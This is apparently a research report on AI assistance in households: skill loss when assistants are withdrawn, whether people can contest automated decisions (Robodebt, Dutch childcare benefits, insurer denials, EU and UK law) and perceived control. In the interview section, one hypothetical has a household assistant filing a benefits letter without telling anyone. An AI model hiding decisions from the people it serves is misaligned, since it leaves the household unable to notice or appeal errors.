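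People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although the difference was not significant in the second experiment. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and some people may have been annoyed to lose the chatbot halfway through. The drop therefore reflects both ability and willingness to try. A household survey would need to measure the two separately, because a parent who can do the bills but no longer feels like it needs a different remedy from one who can't. Paying people for correct answers in some of the tests would help.

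In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Both experiments tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of using AI, so we can't tell from them whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months.

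### The dispute over "cognitive debt"

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without either tool. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without any tools used ChatGPT.

Kosmyna and colleagues found that the ChatGPT users in their study showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting them. They called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt". *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, reports that these effects lingered when people later wrote without AI.

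Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 people. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. According to its results section, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched to ChatGPT, but according to its discussion, they quoted them less accurately. People who wrote with a search engine also had outside help, yet they quoted their essays about as well as those who wrote alone.

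The study is a reason to run a larger study of writing, but it isn't evidence that people who use ChatGPT become worse writers. Weaker connectivity is not the same as weaker ability, and people naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. The study also can't measure how much skill people retained, because the ChatGPT group never wrote an unaided essay at the start.

### When the gains survive

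Other experiments find that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Their unaided essays were also somewhat better.

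Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on tests taken without it. Those who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, with a 95 percent range from 0.08 to 0.29. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found a small positive effect on learning. The estimate stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 when the researchers left out any single study. They found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of maths learning, found weak evidence against such publication bias.

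Much of the disagreement depends on whether people use AI to understand a task or to avoid doing it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays at first but had no advantage a week later, though there were only about half a dozen of these students. Experiments that randomly steer learners towards hints or explanations give stronger support, since unaided scores were higher in four of the six that Contractor and Reyes identified.

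How long people spend studying also matters. Everyone in their experiment studied for about the same time, whereas people at home can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as the others scored the same. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests.

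Families mostly get an assistant to save time on chores, and few parents want it to teach them how electricity tariffs work. The less favourable studies are therefore probably a better guide to household skills than the average experiment with students, which finds a gain. Some designs could reduce the loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how much thinking they were handing over to AI later did about as well without it as people who had never had it.

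*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment with adults outside universities, found no harm once participants no longer had AI, and a modest gain for those with less education. However, the follow-up questions came immediately and were about the same problem that participants had just worked on with AI.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of risks from advanced AI, cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. That description is fair as long as readers take the word "early" seriously. Short experiments show that AI can displace learning, but there is much weaker evidence that people lose skills they already had over the long term.

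### Pilots, drivers and surgeons

Airline pilots have used automation for decades and must be able to take over when it fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or working out which navigation step came next.

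If households are similar, a parent will remember how to make a bank transfer but lose track of which bills are due and which account covers them. A withdrawal test should therefore ask the parent to manage a whole month's bills, because asking them to pay one named bill would not reveal this loss.

People have used satellite navigation for long enough that researchers can study how drivers' own navigation skills change over several years. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes tests of 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory.

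Thirteen people is a very small sample, and nobody assigned them to use GPS. Although GPS has a long history, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *How is GPS used?* that there had been little research on how using it relates to people's ability to navigate unaided.

Medical researchers have studied how fast people lose skills they don't use at all. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while the skill of inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* found that surgical skills don't fade on a single timetable either, partly because complex ones fade sooner.

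Skills often fade only partly. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors a year after training. These figures are shares of the improvement from training, so they can't be compared directly with skill retention as defined above. The review *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that few studies set out mainly to measure decay, and that most follow-ups were short.

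People do many household tasks so rarely that they would get rusty even if they never used AI. A family that renews a benefit claim once a year, for example, may forget how to fill in the form between renewals. An assistant may take away little skill in that case, and measuring how much would require a comparison group of families who don't use one. AI could cause a greater loss of skill in tasks that people used to do every week, such as planning meals within a budget.

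### What carries over to the household

No study described here followed ordinary families for months and then tested them on their own paperwork, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of checking claims, which is the nearest evidence for judging health advice. People were more accurate while they had AI, but they did not get detectably better at judging claims before receiving its help. Over several weeks, they became less accurate on new claims immediately after using AI.

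| Household skill | Closest evidence | Who took part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | Fractions after a short session with a chatbot (Liu and colleagues) | US adults recruited online | Real bills and longer use |
| Reading an official letter | Reading comprehension in the same study | US adults recruited online | Letters about the reader's own life |
| Finding one's way | Spatial memory and GPS use (Dahmani and Bohbot) | 50 regular drivers | Random assignment and a larger retest |
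| Writing a complaint | Unaided essays a week after using AI (Contractor and Reyes) | Undergraduates | A real dispute and repeated use |
| Judging health advice | Accuracy on new claims (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*) | People in a study lasting several weeks | Decisions about their own health |

The reading result probably applies best to household tasks, since the participants were ordinary adults and reading a benefits letter also requires working out what a dense text means. The fractions result is less useful for budgeting, because a calculator can do the arithmetic and the harder part is deciding what the family can do without.

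Researchers have shown the colonoscopy effect only in doctors who searched moving images for small growths many times a week, which has little in common with a parent reading one letter a month. The maths and essay results come from students, who were meant to be learning. A parent who uses an assistant to write a complaint about a faulty washing machine may not want to get better at writing complaints, so failing to learn matters less for them than for the ten-year-old, whose position is close to that of the students.

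### Withdrawal tests at home and natural ones

To run a withdrawal test at home, researchers would test the adults before they get an assistant and again about every six months, along with similar families who don't use one. A session might ask a parent to plan a month's spending from a set of bank statements, find the error in a mock benefits letter and draft a complaint. The letters and statements should change each time but stay equally difficult.

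Researchers also have to decide what other help to allow. A parent who did the bills before using AI would have used a calculator and a search engine, so forbidding them would test something families didn't have to do before AI. One solution is to score the parent first without any help, then with the help that would be available during an outage.

People also cheat on these tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, as did about 25 percent in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Practice can also distort results. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, most of the people who were supposed to stop practising secretly warmed up before their tests.

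Natural withdrawal tests avoid some of these problems because nobody has to stage them. Competitive programmers practise online, where they can use AI, and then enter contests that forbid it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of one practice site from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the paper associates with AI was correlated with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those linked to elite contest teams. Among newer programmers who reached a major university contest, a shift towards this pattern was correlated with better results without AI. Elite programmers had already been selected for their unaided skill, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else's.

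A service outage is the closest natural test for a household, and a legal ban can act like a long outage. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, and estimates that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing the ban also rose, so the programmers may have rediscovered their skills or regained access to an AI.

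A study of outages at home would face the same difficulty, since most families could switch to another chatbot within minutes. Researchers would need to record whether families switched, which bills went unpaid, which deadlines they missed and how long each task took. They could compare families whose assistant failed with families whose assistant kept working on the same days. They may learn very little from a short outage, because a household can put off most paperwork until the service returns. If the outage falls on the last day for a school application, researchers would learn a lot about that family but couldn't repeat the result.

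### Choosing which skills to test

Many skills aren't worth keeping, as the invented figures for reading bills and letters illustrate. Parents with the assistant find 90 percent of errors when it works and 48 percent when it doesn't, while parents who never had one find 57 percent. On average, parents with the assistant find more errors as long as it works more than about 21 percent of the time, and real services are far more reliable than that. A family that gave up its assistant just to protect this skill would miss more errors over the years.

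That argument treats all errors as equal, and it assumes that failures come at random. It doesn't hold if the assistant is most likely to fail on the letters that matter most, or if the family needs the skill to notice that the assistant is wrong. A skill is a good candidate for testing if the answer to most of these questions is yes:

- Does the family need it to check or overrule the assistant?
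- Would a failure be expensive or hard to undo?
- Would the deadline pass before anyone could relearn it?
- Is there nobody else the family could ask in time?

Losing the ability to compare electricity tariffs matters little, because the family could relearn it in an evening and switch tariffs again later. Being able to read a letter about the grandmother's award matters much more, because the time allowed to challenge it may be short and the assistant may have caused the problem. Keeping track of the monthly bills falls in between, and a written list of payments and dates could replace most of the skill.

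Children need a separate list because some skills matter mainly as a basis for learning others. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which adults can leave to a calculator but children need before they can learn algebra. It may be worth testing whether the ten-year-old can read a timetable or compare two prices, even though the parents could safely forget how to do either.

Testing a skill can help maintain it. In the surgical study, continued practice at home prevented the decline, so a monthly withdrawal test would partly train the family taking it. That would be good for the family, but the results would hide the loss in households that aren't tested. Researchers could avoid this by testing some households only at the beginning and end of the study and comparing them with those tested more often.

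## Whether people can challenge automated decisions made about them

A family can check its own assistant carefully and still lose money because of a system it never chose. Insurers, lenders, welfare agencies and online platforms use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. Contestability is the ability to get such decisions explained and corrected. It matters a great deal in dealings with government offices, which people already ask AI for help with unusually often.

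### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly cuts the grandmother's award. Five things have to happen before the mistake is behind her:

1. Someone in the family notices that the office has made a decision, and doesn't mistake the smaller payment for a delay.
2. The office explains the decision well enough for the family to see that a date was wrong.
3. The family appeals before the deadline.
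4. The appeal reaches a reviewer who looks at the facts and has the power to change the decision.
5. The office repays the money and corrects the date, so that the system doesn't cut the award again next month.

An appeal can fail at any of these steps even if the family is right. For example, a reviewer might confirm that the software applied the rules properly to the date it had, without checking whether the date was correct.

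Here is an invented agency that makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a year:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage | Share of all wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Noticed | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| Appealed | 60 | 10% | 6% |
| Reviewed on the merits | 48 | 80% | 4.8% |
| Reversed | 36 | 75% | 3.6% |

The agency corrects only 3.6 percent of its errors, even if it carries out every reversal. This rate is the product of the four shares in the third column (0.60 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.036). The agency can still truthfully announce that 60 percent of these appeals succeed (36 of 60), which makes the process look healthy. The table has no row for explanations because people can appeal without one, but someone who doesn't know the reason for a decision is less likely to appeal and less able to send the right evidence.

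More appeals would help this agency's clients more than better reviewers would. If reviewers reversed every wrong decision they heard on appeal, the agency would correct 6 percent of its errors. If the share of people who appeal after noticing an error doubled, and nothing else changed, it would correct 7.2 percent.

The success rate can also rise while people lose control. If the agency made its appeal form so difficult that only 20 people, all with very strong cases, completed it, and 18 of them won, the success rate would reach 90 percent and the correction rate would fall to 1.8 percent.

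Real agencies can't fill in the top two rows because they don't know which of their decisions are wrong. Their published figures usually start with the appeals.

### Health insurance denials in the United States

US health insurers have to report how many of their refusals people appeal, and KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed the results. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov and counts refusals to pay for treatment that patients have already had. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for older and disabled people and counts refusals of prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. It also includes some older figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative.

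| | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 (in-network claims) | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In Medicare Advantage, four in five appeals succeed at least partly, but insurers reverse fewer than one denial in ten.

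A denial is not necessarily an error, so these percentages don't measure how often errors are corrected. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims, 25 percent were administrative, a category that includes duplicate claims, 36 percent were "other", and only 5 percent concerned medical necessity. Some mistakes also get fixed without an appeal. If a doctor's office corrects a misspelled name and the insurer then pays, the claim doesn't count as denied.

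The 80.7 percent figure may overstate how often Medicare Advantage denials are wrong, because patients and doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win. KFF also points out that some original requests may have lacked documents that the appeal then supplied. If insurers would have overturned the unappealed denials just as often, people missed out on about 2.9 million reversals in 2024. If insurers would have overturned only one in five, people missed out on about 700,000. The published data are consistent with both estimates.

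How often people appeal denials and how often they win also vary by insurer. In Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, members or their doctors appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals. In CVS's plans they appealed 19.9 percent of denials, and in Centene's they won 95.5 percent of their appeals. Because a doctor's office can file the appeal, a high appeal rate may reflect well-staffed clinics more than confident patients.

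Many people don't know their appeal rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Among people with HealthCare.gov-type plans, 34 percent knew about this right. One in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal. That is far higher than the 0.3 percent rate for claims, partly because someone with a dozen small denials may appeal only the expensive one. Counting people, as the survey did, is better for a household indicator.

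Insurers may overturn more denials on appeal when an independent reviewer will check the ones they uphold. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in HealthCare.gov plans. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. The programmes cover different patients and treatments, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. The Medicare Advantage rate did not necessarily fall from 81 to 67 percent in a year, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and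 non-urgent requests.

For 2025, insurers had to publish percentages but not the underlying counts. An insurer that reports overturning 0 percent of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the counts, nobody can calculate what share of all its denials an insurer reversed.

None of these figures separates decisions made by software from those made by people. KFF notes that insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows very little about. A rise in successful appeals could therefore result from a new algorithm, a change in staff or better paperwork from doctors.

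### Appeals against online platforms in Europe

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes. The user can complain to the platform free of charge and then take the case to an independent out-of-court body.

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, calculates that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. Platforms report these numbers themselves,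 and Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions after users objected. The Commission presents this as a gain for users, and it was for those users, but there is no count of the wrong decisions that went unchallenged. The appeal totals also combine automated and human decisions. Platforms could separate them, because each statement of reasons must disclose any use of automated means.

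Independent reviewers see very few of these cases. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. Demand for reviews has grown since. Courthouse News reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible.

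Winning a dispute at Appeals Centre Europe doesn't guarantee a correction, because the Centre's decisions are not binding on platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that, in disputes brought by civil society groups, the Centre knew of only "a handful" of rulings that platforms had acted on. Counting the Centre's rulings as corrected errors would greatly overstate what those groups achieved.

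Most of these disputes matter less than one over a disability benefit. A family loses nothing when a comment is deleted, but a suspended account can be serious for a parent who sells things through it.

### Finding the errors that nobody appeals

To measure each step between a wrong decision and its correction, researchers would need to start with decisions instead of appeals. They could take a random sample of an agency's decisions and have independent experts decide each case again from the full file. They could then ask the households that received wrong decisions whether they noticed the error, got a reason they could understand, appealed, and have received the money they were owed.

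If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, experts would have to review 2,000 files to find 100 errors. That sample would show what share of the errors families noticed, to within about 10 percentage points, but it is too small to measure the final step, correction, because a correction rate of 3.6 percent would yield only about four corrected cases. Researchers would do better to report each step separately and to record whether software decided alone, software recommended and an employee approved, or an employee decided without software.

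The researchers should hold the interviews first and then make sure the agency fixes every error they found. Fixing the errors first would alert the families and inflate the results.

Interviews could also show how an assistant affects a household's chances of challenging a decision. An assistant that reads the post might spot a reduced award on the day the letter arrives. It might also file the letter without telling anyone, so that nobody in the household knows about the decision even though notice was delivered. If the assistant then appeals and wins, the claimant gets the money back, but the family may be unable to do anything when an appeal fails.

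### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two welfare scandals show what a breakdown of contestability is like for families. Neither depended on advanced AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. It took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The agency then sent a debt notice, and people had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

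The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based only on averaged income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports.

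Some people appealed and won. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the Robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but didn't make the agency stop using the formula. It also didn't publish decisions at this level, so people with the same problem couldn't read how others had won.

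Madeleine Masterton avoided the agency's complicated complaints process and went to the Federal Court in 2019, which led to the end of her debt. Another article in The New Daily (2023) reports that she later told the royal commission she still did not know how or why the agency had raised the debt. Her case would count as a success in a table of appeals, even though she never got an explanation.

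In the Netherlands, the tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare and reclaimed the money if it found a problem with the claim. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs themselves might have to return a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to score claims for risk. Officials checked high-scoring claims by hand without seeing the reasons for the scores. A parent's foreign nationality could raise a claim's score.

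For years, Dutch courts gave parents little help because they accepted the all-or-nothing rule. A parent could notice the decision, appeal on time, reach a judge with full power to overturn it, and still lose. Anyone looking at the success rates for those appeals would have concluded that the administration was usually right.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Families already affected | Early 2015, in the pilot | 2014, when officials stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used one childcare agency |
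| Public warning | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | The National Ombudsman's report of August 2017 |
| The practice changes | November 2019 | October 2019, when the highest administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing rule |
| Official inquiry reports | July 2023 | December 2020 |

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021. Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quoted.

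Families in both countries knew that something was wrong years before the authorities admitted it. In the authorities' own accounts, the reclaimed money looked like a saving whether or not anyone had owed it. National averages would not have shown the harm either, because the A$750 million came to almost A$2,000 for each person who paid but only about A$30 for each person in Australia.

### What the law gives people now

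Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has banned decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

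The word "solely" left a gap, because an institution could have an employee confirm whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under the same reasoning, Dutch parents might have argued that the risk model had effectively selected them.

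In February 2025 the court ruled in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It decided that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result can be enough. In the grandmother's case, the office might explain that it would not have cut her award if the hospital date had been a month earlier, which would show the family where the mistake was.

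Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban on automated decisions and making such decisions easier. An early draft from the member states dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In early December they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the old text remained in force.

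Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) requires the institution to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies if an employee signs off on the decision. But it only entitles people to an explanation, so they need another law to get the decision reviewed or recover money they are owed.

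It is unclear when Article 86 will become useful. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and that summer's amendments did not change the article. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, an institution could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems that were already in use comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states have also yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

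The UK relaxed its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they turn a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). Those limits would probably cover the grandmother's disability claim, but not a decision about the parents' loan that used only financial data.

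| | Decisions covered | What people can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person signs them | An explanation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to give their view, human intervention, and a way to contest it |

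How well the UK safeguards protect people depends on details that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is still settling. It consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. The draft excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Humans set Robodebt's averaging formula, so a similar British scheme might fall outside the safeguards even if it issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect debt notices.

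Institutions may not know that the rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports. Many employers also failed to tell candidates clearly how they used automation, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. A rejected applicant can hardly contest an automated decision that the employer hasn't recognised as one. A household survey that asks "Has a computer made an important decision about you this year?" would run into the same problem, so researchers should ask about refusals, cuts and suspensions, and find out from the institution how it made them.

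### When everyone can write an appeal

AI may make appealing much easier. A parent who once gave up on a form can now photograph a letter from the benefits office and have a chatbot draft a reply in minutes. In the invented agency, nine in ten people who noticed an error never appealed, so help could make the largest difference at this step.

Complaints are increasing. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the researcher Chris Schmitz calls the trend "agentic flooding" and has collected 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, submissions were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose faster and faster. Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused these increases. Some of the new submissions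 come from people with legitimate claims that would otherwise have failed.

Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were more than 50 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the increase to housing reform and greater awareness of rights as well as to AI.

Staff still have to read the claims and complaints that people write with AI. Scottish Legal News reports in *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* that claims to the UK's employment tribunals rose 39 percent in a year and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 percent to 64,000, while judges warned that AI was making submissions more numerous and more complex. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that most complaints to British councils had become about ten times as long, and that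 one ran to some 200 pages. The estimate comes from an association of council lawyers, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to check whether those letters contain a real grievance.

Whether families gain depends largely on how many appeals an institution can review. Suppose AI leads 300 people to appeal the invented agency's wrong decisions instead of 60:

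| | Wrong decisions appealed | Reviewed on the merits | Reversed | Success rate of these appeals | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 48 | 36 | 60% | 3.6% |
| The agency hires enough reviewers | 300 | 240 | 180 | 60% | 18% |
| The agency can still review only 48 appeals | 300 | 48 | 36 | 12% | 3.6% |
| Unfounded appeals take up half of those 48 reviews | 300 | 24 | 18 | 6% | 1.8% |

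AI leads to five times as many corrections if there are enough reviewers. When there are too few, the same number of people get their money back as before, though they may be different people, and a family that wrote a careful two-page letter has to wait behind 200-page ones. If AI also makes hopeless appeals easy to file, fewer errors get corrected than before people used chatbots.

Some British institutions have responded with word limits and fixed templates. A template with fields for the date of the decision and the reason it is wrong could help the grandmother, whose case is simple, but would be worse for someone whose case depends on a long medical history. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. That would save time, but if the family's assistant puts the corrected hospital date on page 40 and the council's assistant leaves it out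 of the summary, the reviewer may never see it.

Complaint counts cover only the appeal step, so a sharp rise in them could fit any row of the table. To tell the rows apart, researchers need the number of reversals and how long each one took. Duration matters because an appeal that succeeds after a year would still count as a correction, even though a family living on the award might fall behind on the rent within two months.

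## Whether people feel in control, and what their conversations show

The simplest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them. Their answers measure perceived agency, which can differ from how much control they exercise. For example, a household that has stopped checking its bills can still feel in control. Conversation logs are a second source, because people often reveal in a chat how much of a decision they are handing over.

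### Asking people how much control they have

For decades, the World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries to rate "how much freedom of choice and control" they feel they have in life, from 1 to 10. In its sixth wave, 88,117 people answered, according to IHSN's *How much freedom of choice and control over own life (V55)*, an entry in a catalogue of household surveys. Their average rating works out at 7.1, and 18 percent chose 10.

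The question costs little to ask and allows comparisons over many years, but it is an imprecise way to study AI assistance. People who already answer 10 can't report any improvement. A parent who gets a better job may move from 6 to 8 in the same year that the family loses track of its bills. The wording also combines choice with control, and the labels at the two ends of the scale mention only choice. An assistant that finds sixty electricity tariffs and then picks one without asking gives a family more choice but less control.

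Answers may also reflect general contentment. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists an analysis of 267,870 people in 74 countries, in which those who felt freer and more in control were also more satisfied with their lives (regression coefficient +0.36). Control may make people happier, or cheerful people may rate everything higher.

Psychological scales combine several questions, so the result depends less on how any one is worded. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the example of the Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal and colleagues published in 2017 to measure the control people consciously feel over their mind, body and immediate surroundings. Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the direct feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Beacock and colleagues distinguish this from the broader feeling of being able to shape one's life, which they study.

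A parent who taps "accept" on a new tariff feels in control of the tap. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how earlier exchanges with an AI constrain later ones, notes that keeping the final choice to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over what it does. Narrower questions would help, such as whether the parent could have stopped last month's change of tariff. Researchers can then compare the answers with what the family can do without AI and with what other members say about who decides.

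### What 51 daily users told researchers

In a study funded by Google, Beacock and colleagues looked at why people keep using chatbots and how they think it affects them. Between April and July 2025 they studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. Most said AI had made them more able to shape their lives, and the researchers sorted these gains into five kinds.

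| Kind of gain | What people felt better able to do | Example (names are pseudonyms) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Finish particular tasks | Liam identified a door part from a photo and fixed the door |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used long conversations about philosophy to organise ideas |
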